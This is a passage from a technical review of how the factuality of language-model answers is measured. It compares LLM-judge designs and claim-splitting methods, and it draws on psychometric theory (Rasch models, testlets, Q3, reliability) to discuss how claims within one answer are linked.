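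Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on single sentences, using 10,270 summary sentences with human labels from two more datasets, TofuEval and MSumBench. A model split each sentence into about five claims with FActScore's prompt, and the same five judges checked them. The mean again did better, this time in all ten combinations of judge and dataset. People had passed one sentence that referred to Resolution 20-0386 instead of 21-0386, and another that said a resolution had unanimous support when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it".

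This extension is weaker evidence, because when the annotator reread 20 sentences that people had passed and all five judges had faulted, only nine contained a confirmed error. The judges may be less reliable on small claims than on sentences, and with five claims per sentence, a false alarm is more likely to lower the minimum.

If human labels miss errors, a judge that finds those errors will agree less with the labels. Some of the responses that human raters labelled grounded and GPT-5 rejected on FACTS Grounding may contain mistakes that the raters overlooked. A developer who chooses the judge that agrees best with people might then get one that is too lenient for the all-correct rule.

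### Splitting the answer or splitting the reference

A judge's instructions also need to specify whether omissions count against an answer. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026; not the Zhang who is first author of *Averaging Bias*) compared four sets of instructions. With each set, the judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and returned "supported", "partially supported" or "unsupported" in a single model call. The correct label for an accurate answer that left out part of the reference was "partially supported".

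Zhang built the labels from three existing datasets, taking 200 questions from each and pairing every question with two candidates. One candidate was always a word-for-word copy of the reference, labelled "supported". The other depended on the dataset:

- TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. The second candidate was a false answer, labelled "unsupported".
- ASQA has ambiguous questions that need an answer in several parts. The second candidate gave the first half of those parts, labelled "partially supported".
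- QAMPARI has questions whose answer is a list. The second candidate gave the first half of the list, also labelled "partially supported".

With GPT-4.1 as the judge, every design recognised nearly all the exact copies, so the differences between designs come mainly from the other candidates.

| Design | ASQA accuracy | QAMPARI accuracy | TruthfulQA accuracy | Tokens per call on ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
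| Split the candidate and check each claim against the reference | 56.5% | 92.8% | 97.8% | 475 |
| Follow a holistic rubric without splitting | 72.0% | 99.8% | 96.8% | 410 |
| Split the reference and check whether the candidate covers each claim | 93.3% | 99.5% | 97.3% | 526 |
| Split both | 80.3% | 98.8% | 98.0% | 701 |

On ASQA, the holistic rubric beat splitting the candidate by 7 to 16 points with all four judges that Zhang tested. Splitting the reference beat the rubric by 13 to 21 points with the three judges it was tested with. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate scored about three points higher than the rubric with Gemini Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and at most a point higher with GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6.

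Suppose the reference answer is that Ada Holm was born in Bergen and founded an institute in Tromsø, and the candidate answer is only that she was born in Bergen. A judge that splits the candidate gets one correct claim, and nothing in that claim points to the missing institute. A judge that splits the reference gets two claims and finds that the candidate covers only one. With GPT-4.1, splitting the candidate recognised 16% of the half answers on ASQA, whereas splitting the reference recognised 87%. If the candidate instead contained a misconception, going through its claims would be a natural way to find it.

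The rubric included completeness and the main prompt for splitting the candidate did not, which could have made the comparison unfair. Zhang therefore tried a version of the splitting prompt that included both accuracy and completeness. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6 still scored 78% with it, compared with 88% to 94% with three versions of the rubric. The difference also remained when Zhang changed the length limit on the judge's output.

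Another limitation is that all four prompts asked for the verdict first and any list of claims afterwards. Unless the judge worked through the claims before giving its verdict, the list may just justify that verdict after the fact. The experiment therefore tests the effect of telling a judge to split an answer within one call. It doesn't show how a pipeline like SAFE, which judges each claim separately, would perform on the same answers.

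### Completeness or absence of error?

The ranking of the designs on ASQA depends on treating omissions as faults. To check this, Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates, 20 from each dataset, and agreed with the constructed labels on 51. The other nine were half answers from ASQA that Zhang considered fully supported. One gave December 6, 1865 as the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The constructed label was "partially supported" because the reference also covered the amendment's passage, but Zhang accepted the answer because the date was correct.

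The table shows how many of the 60 verdicts matched each set of labels.

| Judge and labels | Split the candidate | Holistic rubric | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, constructed labels | 49 | 50 | 56 |
| GPT-4.1, Zhang's labels | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, constructed labels | 48 | 50 | 55 |
| Gemini Flash Lite, Zhang's labels | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The order of the methods reverses although their verdicts are the same. Splitting the reference is best at noticing omissions, so it loses the most when omissions stop counting as faults. Splitting the candidate and using the rubric differ by only one or two answers, and the labels come from one person who may have known the judges' verdicts, so these results can't show which method people in general would agree with. They do show that the large lead for splitting the reference on ASQA came from detecting incomplete answers,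 which doesn't imply that it is better at detecting false ones.

A test on model-written answers gave less clear results. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 50 ASQA questions, and Zhang labelled the full answers "supported" and shortened versions "partially supported". The rubric agreed with these labels more often than splitting the candidate did. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, for example, the rubric agreed on 113 of 200 answers and splitting the candidate agreed on 76. Splitting the reference accepted only 16% to 38% of the full answers, but many of these rejections could be right, because nobody had checked that the full answers covered the whole reference. A quarter of the "shortened" answers also had the same content as the full ones, so this test is weak evidence about which judge is best.

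FACTS Multimodal, a benchmark of questions about images in the same suite as FACTS Grounding, scores the two standards separately and then combines them. People listed facts for each image and marked the essential ones. A response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing in the list, the image or common knowledge. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro (64.7% of responses versus 58.8%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% versus 67.7%). Gemini had the higher combined pass rate, at 46.9% versus 44.1%.

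The combined verdict can be harsh. One response failed because it said the artist's name on a mural was in white when it was in black, although it otherwise described the mural correctly and covered all four essential facts. An evaluator who wants to know whether readers would learn what the mural shows might prefer the coverage score, but someone checking captions before publication would probably want to know about the colour error.

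FACTS Grounding sets a lower standard of completeness, requiring only that a response address the request. Splitting its documents the way Zhang split references would be a mistake, since a good summary leaves out most of a document.

### Does splitting help a checker find errors?

If the aim is only to find errors, the choice between checking a whole text and checking its parts depends on which leads to fewer mistakes by the checker. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) tested this in *MiniCheck* with ten datasets of human-labelled sentences, most of them written by language models. According to one sentence, some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but experts disagree. In the source, an expert disagreed only about labour. The sentence splits into four claims, and the source supports all of them except the claim that experts disagree about weather.

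Splitting hardly helped on average, although such cases suggest that it should. Tang and colleagues counted a sentence as supported only if every claim in it passed. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported sentences accepted and the share of unsupported sentences rejected, from 75.3% to 75.6%. For seven smaller checkers, the change ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 3.3.

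Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tried to explain why only some earlier studies had found a benefit from decomposition. They gave several checkers either a whole text or the claims that three splitters had produced from it. In the table, AlignScore and MiniCheck are small models trained for checking, and the figures are again balanced accuracy.

| Text | Checker | Not split | VeriScore's splitter | WiCE's splitter | FActScore's splitter |
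|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers | GPT-4o mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

Splitting helped the weak AlignScore slightly on Wikipedia claims but made the stronger MiniCheck worse. MiniCheck improved a little on the longer ChatGPT answers, where it performed poorly on the whole text. FActScore's splitter, which produced the most claims, reduced the stronger checkers' performance the most.

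Hu and colleagues explain this as a balance between easier decisions and extra mistakes. In their notation, A is the checker's accuracy, E is the combined rate of mistakes from splitting and from searching for evidence on many claims, and e is the rate for a single search. Splitting helps if

A(parts) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e)

Suppose E is 10% and e is 2%. A weak checker that is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of parts would improve from 0.59 to 0.72, while a strong checker that is right about 90% of whole texts and 95% of parts would fall from 0.88 to 0.86. These numbers are invented, and Hu and colleagues did not measure E or e, so the formula is more an explanation of their results than a way to predict new ones.

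They tested this on passages of different lengths, made by joining one to nine sentences from Bing Chat answers, and had GPT-4o split each passage into a fixed number of claims. For single sentences, F1, a measure of accuracy, fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence passages, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. In general, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences. FActScore's splitter usually makes several claims per sentence, which is well above that limit.

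This fits the difference between MiniCheck and FACTS Grounding. Tang and colleagues split single sentences and found little benefit, while Jacovi and colleagues had judges divide whole responses into sentences and found a large benefit. Correcting the claims after splitting can also repair some of the damage. When Hu and colleagues had a model look for errors in FActScore's claims and rewrite them, GPT-4o mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy without splitting.

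*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) later found similar conditions. Splitting claims improved the checking of social-media rumours when each part came with its own evidence, raising F1 by 0.06. Attaching the same evidence to every part made almost no difference, and on another dataset splitting without matching evidence lowered F1 by 0.07. A pipeline that splits an answer but searches badly may therefore do worse than one that doesn't split.

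Splitting a claim can also reduce accuracy when the model already reasons at length. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) tested claims about numbers with a method that generates several attempts at reasoning and picks one. Adding sub-questions made the verdicts less accurate, mainly because some concerned side issues and misdirected the reasoning. The sub-questions also added little, because the separate attempts already covered different parts of the claim.

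However, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) identifies a recurring error in which a checker accepts a claim with several parts because the evidence supports some of them. The two gene-variant sentences in *CREDENCE* show the same error. A stronger model may need less help with such claims, but the experiments don't establish that current judges no longer make this mistake.

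### The cost of a verdict and how to audit it

A holistic grade is often cheaper than grading in parts, but not always by much. Tang and colleagues spent $107 to check about 13,000 claims whole with GPT-4 and $212 to check them in parts. Their own small checker, which was nearly as accurate as GPT-4, checked the claims whole for $0.24, so the choice of checker affected the cost far more than splitting did. In Zhang's single-call comparison, splitting the reference on ASQA took about 28% more tokens than the holistic rubric, while splitting the candidate on TruthfulQA took slightly fewer tokens than the rubric. Searching separately for every claim would add much more to the cost than these differences do.

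Splitting is easier to justify when someone needs to know what is wrong with an answer. If a judge returns only "inaccurate" for the answer about Ada Holm, an editor has to check her birth, the prize, the institute and the money. A list of claims with verdicts would show the editor that the error is in the claim about the prize. Tang and colleagues recommend splitting for this purpose, even though it barely improved their checkers' accuracy. They think it may still be needed to find evidence when no document is supplied.

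The sentence-by-sentence prompts for FACTS Grounding offer a compromise. With its best prompt, GPT-4o gave each sentence a label, a short reason and, if it judged the sentence supported, a quotation from the document that a person can compare with the sentence. Jacovi and colleagues also had the judge check each sentence again using only the quoted passage. With this second check, GPT-4o accepted 18% of ungrounded responses instead of 32%, but rejected 39% of grounded responses instead of 17%. Quotations make an accepted sentence quick to check, but confirming that a claim has no support still requires reading the document.

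## How does psychometrics treat test items that depend on one another?

Psychometrics is the measurement of abilities and other traits from people's answers to tests. Researchers have studied dependent questions for decades, mainly because reading exams often include several questions about one passage. A student who misunderstands the passage may get most of them wrong, just as the mistake about Ada Holm's prize made three of the six claims about her false. Many of the methods for scoring such questions could also work for claims in a model's answer. The main obstacle is that students in an exam usually answer the same questions, whereas language models' answers can contain different claims.

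### Ability, difficulty and local independence

Item response theory predicts how likely a person is to answer a question correctly, given the person's ability and the properties of the question, which psychometricians call an item. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, review the theory, which most large international school assessments use. Its simplest form is the Rasch model:

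P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both measured in logits. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. It is 73% if ability is one logit higher and 88% if two logits higher. Because the formula has separate parameters for ability and difficulty, an examiner who knows the items' difficulties can compare people who answered different items.

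The theory also assumes local independence, which means that once the examiner knows a person's ability, success on one item says nothing more about success on another. The chance of getting both right is then the product of the two separate chances:

P(both correct, given θ) = P(item 1 correct, given θ) × P(item 2 correct, given θ)

Results on the two items can still be related across a whole class. Suppose half the students are strong and have a 90% chance on each item, while the other half are weak and have a 30% chance. Overall, 60% of the class gets item 2 right, but among students who got item 1 right, 75% do, because most of them are strong. Within the strong group, it is 90% whether or not they got item 1 right, so local independence holds. It fails if the result on item 1 still helps to predict the result on item 2 among students of equal ability.

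Questions that share a passage often break the assumption. If the passage is about glaciers, a student who already knows about glaciers has an advantage on every question over classmates who read equally well. The Rasch model has no term for this advantage, so it treats five correct answers about glaciers as five separate pieces of evidence of reading ability.

### Where testlets come from

Exam writers grouped questions around a shared text, map or table for about a century before these groups were called testlets. Wainer, Bradlow and Wang (2007) explain in *What's a Testlet and Why Do We Need Them?* that grouping saved time, because reading a long passage to answer only one question is wasteful. But each additional question about a 250-word passage is harder to make different from the earlier ones, and eventually another question adds too little information to be worth asking.

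Howard Wainer and Gerard Kiely proposed the name "testlet" for such a group in 1987, a year after developing the idea in a report, *CATs, Testlets, and Test Construction* (Wainer and Kiely, 1986). They were concerned with adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question based on the previous answers. These tests are efficient because they avoid questions that are far too easy or too hard for the person, but a program that chooses questions one by one can accidentally put together two that affect each other.

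Wainer and colleagues illustrate this with a question asking which of four things does not contain "carbon dioxide (CO2)". Reading it makes it easier to answer a later question asking for the chemical symbol of carbon dioxide. Everyone taking a paper exam gets the same hint, but only some students get it in an adaptive test.

Wainer and Kiely's solution was to have the computer build a test from whole groups of questions, called testlets. Experts write and check the questions in a testlet as a set, and everyone who receives the testlet gets the same questions in the same order. This controls hints between questions, but the questions within a testlet still depend on one another, so the scoring has to account for that.

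### Shared causes and direct links

Two questions can depend on each other because something else affects the answers to both, or because the answer to one affects the answer to the other. Kang, Liu and Ying (2017), in *A Graphical Diagnostic Classification Model*, call the first kind underlying dependence and the second surface dependence, following a 1997 paper by Chen and Thissen. Underlying dependence arises, for example, when knowledge of glaciers affects the answers to two questions about them. Li (2009), in *An Information Correction Method for Testlet-Based Test Analysis*, gives the similar example of students who do better on a passage's questions than others of the same general ability because its topic especially interests them.

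Two questions are directly linked if, for example, the first asks for the area of a field and the second asks how much seed the field needs. A student who gets the area wrong will probably get the amount of seed wrong too, even with the right method. At the extreme, Kang and colleagues point out, the second result repeats the first and adds no information about the student's ability.

A teacher could tell these cases apart by revealing the correct answer to question 1. The answer would help a student work out the amount of seed, but would do little for one whose problem was unfamiliarity with farming.

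Both kinds of dependence occur in the answer about Ada Holm. The claims about her birthplace and birth year share a cause, which is how much the model learned about her, while the claim about the institute's funding is directly linked to the claim about the prize. Correcting the prize would remove one objection to the funding claim but wouldn't affect the claim about her birth year.

### How Q3 detects dependence

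Q3, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984, is a standard statistic for checking whether items depend on one another. The examiner first fits a model that assumes local independence and uses it to predict each person's chance of answering each item correctly. The residual is the actual result, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, minus this chance. A person with a 70% chance has a residual of 0.3 if they answer correctly and −0.7 if they don't. Q3 is the correlation between two items' residuals across everyone who answered both.

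If the same students do unexpectedly well on both items, Q3 is positive. This suggests that the items have something in common besides the ability the test is meant to measure. *Local Dependency and Rasch Measures* (Baghaei, 2008) gives uncorrelated residuals as the condition for local independence. In practice, the expected Q3 for independent items is slightly below zero, because the examiner estimates ability from the same answers.

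In the Rasch model, the usual estimate of a person's ability makes the predicted number of correct answers equal to the actual number. Each person's residuals therefore add up to zero, so a positive residual on one item requires negative ones elsewhere. If all n items have equally variable residuals, the average correlation between them must be

average Q3 = −1 ÷ (n − 1)

If items are locally independent, the expected Q3 between two of them is −0.025 on a test of 41 items, which is small enough to ignore. On a test of six items it is −0.2, so a Q3 of zero would be a sign of positive dependence.

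A shared cause and a direct link between items can both produce a high Q3, so a high value doesn't show which kind of dependence is present. Kang and colleagues add that statistics of this type compare only two items at a time, so they can miss more complicated patterns, and that they work poorly when few people have answered both items. The need for enough respondents is a serious problem for factuality evaluation. Wanner and colleagues' comparison of splitters covered 12 language models, which would be a very small sample for a correlation even if all 12 had made the same claims.

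### What happens if an examiner ignores dependence

The best-known consequence is that a test looks more reliable than it is. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people tested:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ variance of observed scores

Examiners can't observe true scores, so they usually estimate the reliability of a single test with Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how well the questions agree with each other. Alpha is high if students who do well on one question also do well on the others. But questions on the same passage agree partly because they share the passage, and alpha counts that agreement as if it came from the students' ability.

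To see how large the effect can be, suppose a test has 40 questions. Differences in students' ability have a variance of 1, differences in how well a student handles a particular passage have a variance of 0.5, and chance adds a variance of 8 to each question. The variance of students' average scores is then 1 + 0.5 ÷ (number of passages) + 8 ÷ 40, where only the first term reflects ability.

| Test of 40 questions | Alpha from single questions | Actual reliability |
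|---|---|---|
| 40 passages with one question each | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 passages with 10 questions each | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| 2 passages with 20 questions each | 0.86 | 0.69 |

As the questions cover fewer passages, the test gets worse but alpha rises. An examiner can avoid this by adding up the scores within each passage and calculating alpha from those totals. The last column shows the results.

Studies of real exams have found the same problem. Sireci, Thissen and Wainer (1991), in *On the Reliability of Testlet-Based Tests IRT*, show how to calculate reliability from testlets and conclude that the traditional figures for two reading tests, each built from four testlets, were substantial overestimates. Wainer and Lukhele (1997), in *How Reliable is the TOEFL Test?*, examined four versions of a test of English for non-native speakers. Ignoring dependence overestimated the reliability of the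 reading testlets by as much as 40%, and the version with the longest testlets had the most dependence. The listening testlets had much less dependence, and the overestimate for the whole test was very small.

The TOEFL result suggests that dependence matters less when a score combines many different sections. A factuality score based on a few long answers is more like the reading section alone, because every claim belongs to an answer and often shares a topic with dozens of others.

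Wainer and Thissen (1998), in *How Is Reliability Related to the Quality of Test Scores?*, describe clusters of dependent items as making a test multidimensional. A reading exam with a glacier passage measures reading ability and, to some extent, knowledge of glaciers. They discuss the 1994 version of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, which put more emphasis on questions about passages. A fall in its measured reliability wouldn't necessarily mean the questions had become worse, since the older estimates may have been too high for tests with passages.

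Ignoring dependence can also exaggerate the differences between people. Baghaei gave 160 people four passages, each with 25 gaps where the second half of a word was missing. Estimated abilities ranged over 5.3 logits when each gap was treated as a separate item, and 4.5 when each passage was treated as one item. With a pass mark of +1 logit, four people who passed on the first analysis failed on the second.

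The first analysis produced a wider range because it treated a passage that someone found easy as up to 25 separate successes. Baghaei chose this kind of test because its gaps were likely to depend strongly on one another, so the effect may be smaller on other tests. Converting the results to another scale could remove the difference in range, but reliability would still be overestimated.

The order of the 160 people hardly changed, but this is not good evidence that rankings of language models would also stay the same. When everyone takes the same test, both of Baghaei's analyses rank people by their total number of correct answers, so the analyses could differ only in the distances between people. Language models make different claims from one another, so their order is not fixed in this way.

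### Four remedies and what they cost

The most drastic remedy is to ask only one question per passage. The US military did this in the late 1980s, when it made its entrance test adaptive and used a scoring method that required independent items. Wainer and colleagues report that the old version typically had passages of about 300 words with five questions each. The developers also cut the passages to about 120 words, because 300 seemed like too much reading for one question.

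The new reading section had a correlation of only 0.38 with the old one, while the median for the other sections was 0.72. Its scores were also more closely related to vocabulary scores than the old section's had been. Lower precision could explain some of the low correlation, but the closer link with vocabulary suggests that the new section was also measuring something different. An evaluator who replaced long biographies with single short questions would remove dependence between claims in the same way, and would also risk measuring something different.

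**One score per testlet.** A less drastic remedy keeps all the questions but treats the passage as a single item with partial credit. A student who answers three of the five questions correctly scores 3 on that item. Wainer and colleagues cite Paul Rosenbaum's 1988 proof that a model with one ability can still hold between testlets when local independence fails within them. The examiner therefore doesn't need to know why the five questions depend on each other, as long as the dependence stays inside the testlet.

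Baghaei notes that a single combined score loses statistical and diagnostic information. Two students can both score 3 by getting different questions right, and the score does not show which ones each student missed. For Holm, a score of 3 out of 6 would not show an editor that the prize was the problem.

**The testlet model.** This model keeps the separate items and adds a term for how a particular person gets on with a particular passage. Luo (2018), in *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods*, gives it as

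P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−a(θ − b − γ))

The new term γ is the extra difficulty the passage poses for this person. It is the same for every question on the passage, and is negative for someone who already knows the topic. It averages zero across people, and its variance measures the strength of the dependence. If the variance is zero, local independence holds. The remaining term, a, measures how sharply an item separates people of higher and lower ability.

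Suppose a student has a 50% chance of answering each of five questions about a passage correctly. If the questions are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 3%. Suppose instead that half of these students find the passage one logit easier than expected and half find it one logit harder, so their chance on each question is either 73% or 27%. The average is still 50%, but the share who get all five right rises to 10.5%. In the same way, dependence between claims can change how many answers pass the all-correct rule without changing factual precision.

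The testlet model needs a lot of data. Luo tested three ways of estimating it on simulated exams with samples of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 people. The methods were about equally accurate, but some failed to reach a solution when the sample and the testlet effect were both small. In a factuality evaluation, language models take the place of the people, and few evaluations include even 50 models.

**The bifactor model.** The testlet model assumes that a passage affects its questions in fixed proportion to how strongly they depend on ability. But knowing about glaciers might help a lot with a question on why ice flows and very little with one on the author's tone. The bifactor model allows for this by giving each item two weights, one for general ability and one for the passage:

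P(correct) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a₁θ + a₂s − b))

Here s is the person's strength on the passage, and a₁ and a₂ can differ freely from item to item. Luo explains that the testlet model is a special case in which a₂ is tied to a₁. The bifactor model has more numbers to estimate, so it usually requires even more data.

Both models suit items that share a cause better than items that depend directly on one another. Kang and colleagues point out that both models also need someone to decide in advance which items belong together. Their alternative is a graph in which a line joins any two items that remain related after the model has accounted for the abilities being tested. The method finds the lines from the data and assumes there are few. However, the lines have no direction, so the graph could show that the claims about Holm's prize and her funding are related but not which one depends on the other.

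**Conditional models.** For direct links, an examiner can let the difficulty of a later item depend on the result of an earlier one. Wang, Berger and Burdick (2013), in *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing*, mention that Andrich and Kreiner changed the Rasch model in this way in 2010. In a simple version, the difficulty of item 2 is

b₂ − d if the person got item 1 right, and b₂ + d if the person got it wrong

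A student whose ability equals b₂ would have a 50% chance of answering item 2 correctly if the items were independent. If d is 1, the chance is 73% after a correct answer to item 1 and 27% after an incorrect one.

If an examiner ignores the dependence between two items, the estimated difficulty of the later one can be wrong. In *The Effects of Local Item Dependence on Estimates of Ability* (Sideridis, 2011), 94 psychology students solved a series of Chinese tangram puzzles. When the model allowed the fourth and fifth puzzles to affect each other, the fifth appeared easier than it had at first. This result comes from one pair of puzzles and a small sample, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

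Dependent claims need a less symmetrical formula, with separate adjustments for when the first claim is true and when it is false. If Holm won no prize, the claim that prize money paid for her institute cannot be true, so its chance should be zero. If she did win, the claim might be true or false, because she could have spent the money on something else. A single d cannot represent this, since a value large enough to bring the first chance close to zero would bring the second close to 100%. An evaluator who follows Strawson might instead treat the funding claim as a question that the model never reached.

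A conditional model keeps a result for every item, but the examiner has to know which items depend on which others. Someone can work this out once for an exam, but an evaluator of long answers would have to do it again for each new text.

Li avoids most of this modelling by keeping the simple formula and correcting only its margin of error with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance of an average. In simulated tests, the correction worked for different testlet lengths and strengths of dependence. It does not change the ability estimates, so it cannot correct a score based on counting the wrong things.

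### Treating language models as examinees

A factuality evaluation can use these methods by treating each language model as an examinee and each claim as an item. A testlet can be all the claims written for one prompt or a smaller group of linked claims. Grouping by prompt suits claims that share a cause, because a model's knowledge of Ada Holm affects everything it writes about her. A smaller group suits claims that depend directly on one another. For Holm, it would contain the claims about the prize, the reason for it, the institute and the funding, but not those about her birth.

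| In an exam | In a factuality evaluation | Where the comparison breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Examinee | Language model | An evaluation usually has very few models |
| Item | Claim | The model writes the claim, and the splitter decides what it contains |
| Testlet | Prompt, or group of linked claims | Models make different numbers of claims for one prompt |
| Item difficulty | How hard a claim is to get right | Other models may never make the same claim |
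| Correct answer | Supported claim | A claim can be true but lack support in the evidence |

The comparison helps to separate two reasons why the claims in an answer may all be false. If Holm is so obscure that every model gets the facts about her wrong, the prompt is difficult. If one model gets them wrong while others that are no better in general get them right, the testlet model represents this as the extra difficulty γ. An evaluator who tests only one model cannot distinguish the two reasons. Both could contribute to the low precision that Min and colleagues found in ChatGPT's biographies of obscure people.

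An automatic checker can also introduce dependence between verdicts. If it retrieves a page about a different Ada Holm, it may reject several true claims. These errors are correlated even if the model's knowledge of each fact was independent. School exams have a similar problem when one marker grades all of a student's essays, but multiple-choice tests do not.

### Models choose their own questions

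The most serious problem with the comparison is that models do not answer the same items. Asked about Holm, one model may give only her birthplace and profession, while another also describes her prizes and funding. The second model has attempted harder facts, but factual precision does not adjust for difficulty.

In the following invented example, model B is more accurate than model A on both easy and hard facts but has lower precision because it includes more hard ones.

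| | Accuracy on easy facts | Accuracy on hard facts | Share of claims that are easy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 80% | 88% |
| Model B | 97% | 70% | 40% | 81% |

Examiners have studied this problem because some exams let students choose which questions to answer. The scores are fair only if examiners can equate them, which means adjusting them for differences in difficulty. In *On Examinee Choice in Educational Testing*, Wainer and Thissen (1994) conclude that equating is possible for some of these exams but takes extra work, including collecting data from motivated students who are not self-selected. They consider it impossible for portfolios, which are collections of work that may amount to a different test for each student. Long answers from language models are more like portfolios than like exams with a few optional questions.

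When students choose which questions to answer, nobody knows how they would have done on the ones they avoided. *On the Viability of Some Untestable Assumptions in Equating Exams* (Thissen, Wainer and Wang, 1993) describes an experiment in which students chose among several multiple-choice questions but then had to answer all of them. Thissen and colleagues concluded that a test can offer choice and remain fair only when the choice is unnecessary. For instance, choice would do no harm if all the questions were equally hard for everyone, but students would then gain nothing from choosing.

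Which questions students choose may also be informative. Thissen and Wainer (1992) argue in *Choosing* that these choices alone could measure proficiency about as reliably as marking the answers. Similarly, a language model may omit Holm's prizes because it has no reliable information about them. If so, the omission reveals a gap in its knowledge, but it is also good behaviour because the alternative was to invent a prize.

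How much this matters depends on the purpose of the score. Wainer and Thissen call choice "anathema to standardized testing" unless the differences between the choices are irrelevant to what is being tested. If evaluators want to know how much of a model's writing is false, the model's selection of claims is part of what they are measuring, and precision needs no adjustment for it. But if they want to know which model has more accurate knowledge, the selection distorts the comparison, and model A's lead in the table above is misleading.

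Wang and colleagues studied a reading programme that is fairly close to the situation with language models. Each student picked an article from a list suited to their level, and a computer then removed words at random for the student to fill in. Two students rarely received the same item, so the researchers could not estimate item difficulties from the answers. Instead, they assumed that the difficulties of an article's items varied randomly around an average set by the complexity of its text. To account for dependence between items, they also added one random effect for each article a student read and another for each day.

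An evaluator could try something similar by predicting the difficulty of claims from how well known their subject is. Earlier comparisons of predicted and actual success rates supported the reading programme's assumption about text complexity, and a factuality evaluation would need its own comparison. Even better predictions might not account for the model's choice of claims. In the reading programme, students chose the article but the computer chose the missing words. A language model chooses every claim, so it may avoid the facts about a famous person that it would get wrong.

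### Reference facts as common items

A fixed list of reference facts would give every model the same items, however much or little it writes. Suppose an evaluator lists 20 facts about Holm and checks which of them each model states correctly. The share of models that state a fact correctly indicates how difficult that fact is, and the evaluator can calculate Q3 for any two facts or fit a testlet model if there are enough models. The lists that Liu and colleagues built for VeriFact could serve this purpose, although they used them to measure recall.

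The facts about Holm would still depend on each other, because they concern the same person and some presuppose others. But these links would be the same for every model, so someone would need to identify them only once. The evaluator could also choose facts with few links between them, as exam writers do when they avoid questions that reveal each other's answers.

One drawback is that a model can miss an item either by getting it wrong, such as giving Holm's birthplace as Oslo, or by leaving it out. Recording correct statements, contradictions and omissions separately would distinguish the two, but the evaluator still would not know whether a model that omitted the birthplace could have given it.

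The list also cannot detect false claims on matters it doesn't cover. If it contains nothing about prizes, a model can invent several without losing credit. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model's answers are false therefore also has to check the claims the model makes. The choice of reference facts matters too. GPT-4o's results differed greatly between VeriFact's two sets.

Asking models a direct question about each fact would remove most omissions, much as Thissen and colleagues required their students to answer every question. It would compare models' knowledge of Holm more fairly, but it would not test which facts they include in a biography or whether they connect those facts correctly.

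## How strongly are the claims in one answer linked, and how does that widen the margin of error?

An evaluator who checks 3,000 claims from 100 answers has fewer than 3,000 independent pieces of evidence if claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. The stronger this tendency, the fewer independent pieces there are. Published measurements of it range from near zero to large, partly because some leave out the effect of factors shared by the whole answer, such as an obscure topic.

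### Does one error lead to another?

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people and checked the claims with BAFE, which had agreed with human annotators on 89% of claims. They recorded each claim as 1 if it was unsupported and 0 if it was supported, in the order of the text, and calculated the autocorrelation within each answer:

r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) ÷ Σ (xₜ − x̄)²

Here xₜ is the value for claim t, x̄ is the share of unsupported claims in that answer, and k is the distance between two claims. On average, r was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart. Some of the 0.1 may not come from the model, because neighbouring claims often come from the same sentence and can overlap.

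Zhao and colleagues tested whether an early error causes later ones by changing a fact in the first sentence and having GPT-4o write the rest again. In one biography, they changed Harrison Ford's date of birth from July 13, 1942 to July 14, 1943.

| Precision | First sentence | Second sentence | All sentences after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original first sentence | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| First sentence with planted error | 83.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% |

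The planted error lowered the precision of the second sentence by only half a point, and the text after the first sentence was slightly more accurate overall. That text also contained fewer claims (58.6 instead of 60.4), so the model may have left out some details it would have got wrong.

However, very little in a biography depends on the exact date of birth. Changing Ada Holm's birth year from 1931 to 1932 would not make any other claim about her false, whereas a false claim that she won a prize could lead the model to invent a reason for the award and a use for the money. The experiment is good evidence that a wrong detail at the start of a biography does not cause errors in the rest, but it provides much less evidence about the effects of errors in parent claims.

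### Why longer answers are less precise

GPT-4o's biographies got less accurate as they got longer. Precision was 94.5% when Zhao and colleagues asked for 100 words, 92.2% for 200 words and 90.5% for 500. For descriptions of other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, precision fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

The amount of preceding text does not seem to be the cause. When GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life and then wrote 200 words about their career, the precision of the career section stayed at about 92.5% whether the early-life section was short or long.

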